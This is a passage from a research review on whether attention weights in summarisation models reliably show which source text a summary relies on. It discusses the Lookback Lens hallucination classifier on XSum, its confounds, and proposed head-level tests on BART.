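Chuang and colleagues next used the classifier to guide summaries of 1,000 XSum articles. The model produced eight continuations of eight tokens each, the classifier selected the one it rated highest, and this was repeated until the summary was finished. According to GPT-4o, the share of correct summaries rose from 49.0 to 58.6 percent. The same procedure with hidden-state classifiers gave only 47.5 to 48.9 percent, so choosing between several continuations doesn't explain the gain. A text-based model reached 59.0 percent, but it was trained on about 731,000 labelled examples, compared with about 1,000 CNN/DailyMail summaries for the lookback classifier.

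Attention carries information about an extreme summary, even one that shares few words with its article. This information is spread across many heads. The ten heads with the largest coefficients gave an AUROC of only 71.2, while a hundred gave 82.8. More attention to the source went with supported text in some heads and with unsupported text in others, so a plain average would partly cancel these signals. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the second kind of head may keep the output consistent with what the model has already written.

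The ratio may partly reflect the length of the summary rather than use of the source, because it changes as the summary grows even if the split of attention doesn't. In the example with 0.8 on the article and 0.2 on the summary, the ratio rises from 0.17 at 20 summary tokens to 0.50 at 100. If errors are more common at some points in a summary than at others, the classifier could predict them partly from position. Attention to a sink at the start of the prompt might also count as attention to the source, though it suggests that the model isn't using the source. Chuang and colleagues didn't test the effect of changing the attention weights, so the classifier can flag likely errors but doesn't show what causes them.

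### Conditions for trusting a heat map

The table lists the conditions under which these studies would lead us to expect attention weights to be informative.

| Condition | Has anyone tested it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Little mixing before the attention step | Yes, in classifiers | Weights agree much better with other measures |
| Sharp attention | Yes, in recurrent classifiers | Helps only slightly |
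| Selected or weighted heads instead of an average | Yes, in language models, including on news summaries | Clearly better, but not tested on XSum for finding source text |
| Copying instead of rewording | Only copying | Masking the heads that copy breaks retrieval |
| The same pattern in several training runs | Yes, in classifiers and a small summariser | Depends on the dataset and the head |

Sharp attention helps less than one might expect, even though it leaves little total attention for the low-weight tokens. If the favoured token is a sink, the low-weight tokens may still supply almost everything the head contributes. Even if it isn't a sink, the mixing problem remains, because the same information may be available at other positions.

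None of these studies directly compared the same heads on copied and reworded text. We expect attention to be less reliable when the model rewords, since there may be no single token to attend to. The XSum result from *Lookback Lens* doesn't contradict this, because judging whether a summary is supported is easier than finding the source words it is based on.

Speed is the best reason to still use attention weights, given that every positive result about source words depends on an intervention. Once the coefficients are fixed, AT2 takes less than half the time of a single run of the model. A removal test on a sample of texts can therefore justify fast explanations for many others, but only if those texts resemble the sample. Speed is also the best reply to a similar objection mentioned in *Order in the Court*, that researchers needn't worry about the faithfulness of attention when other measures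 of importance already exist.

The same approach could test attention on extreme summaries by fitting a coefficient to each of BART's 192 cross-attention heads on XSum and comparing the resulting ranking of sentences with the annotators' source sentences. Plain averaging of PEGASUS's attention weights did badly on that comparison. If learned coefficients did much better, averaging would be the likely cause of the poor result. If they didn't, the weights themselves would be a poor guide to the sources of reworded summaries.

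The coefficients of the 12 heads that Cao and Wang masked on XSum would also be worth checking. High values would suggest that those heads attend to the text BART depends on, making it more surprising that masking left ROUGE unchanged. Low values would be harder to interpret, because a head can matter to the summary even if its attention adds no predictive value beyond that of the other heads.
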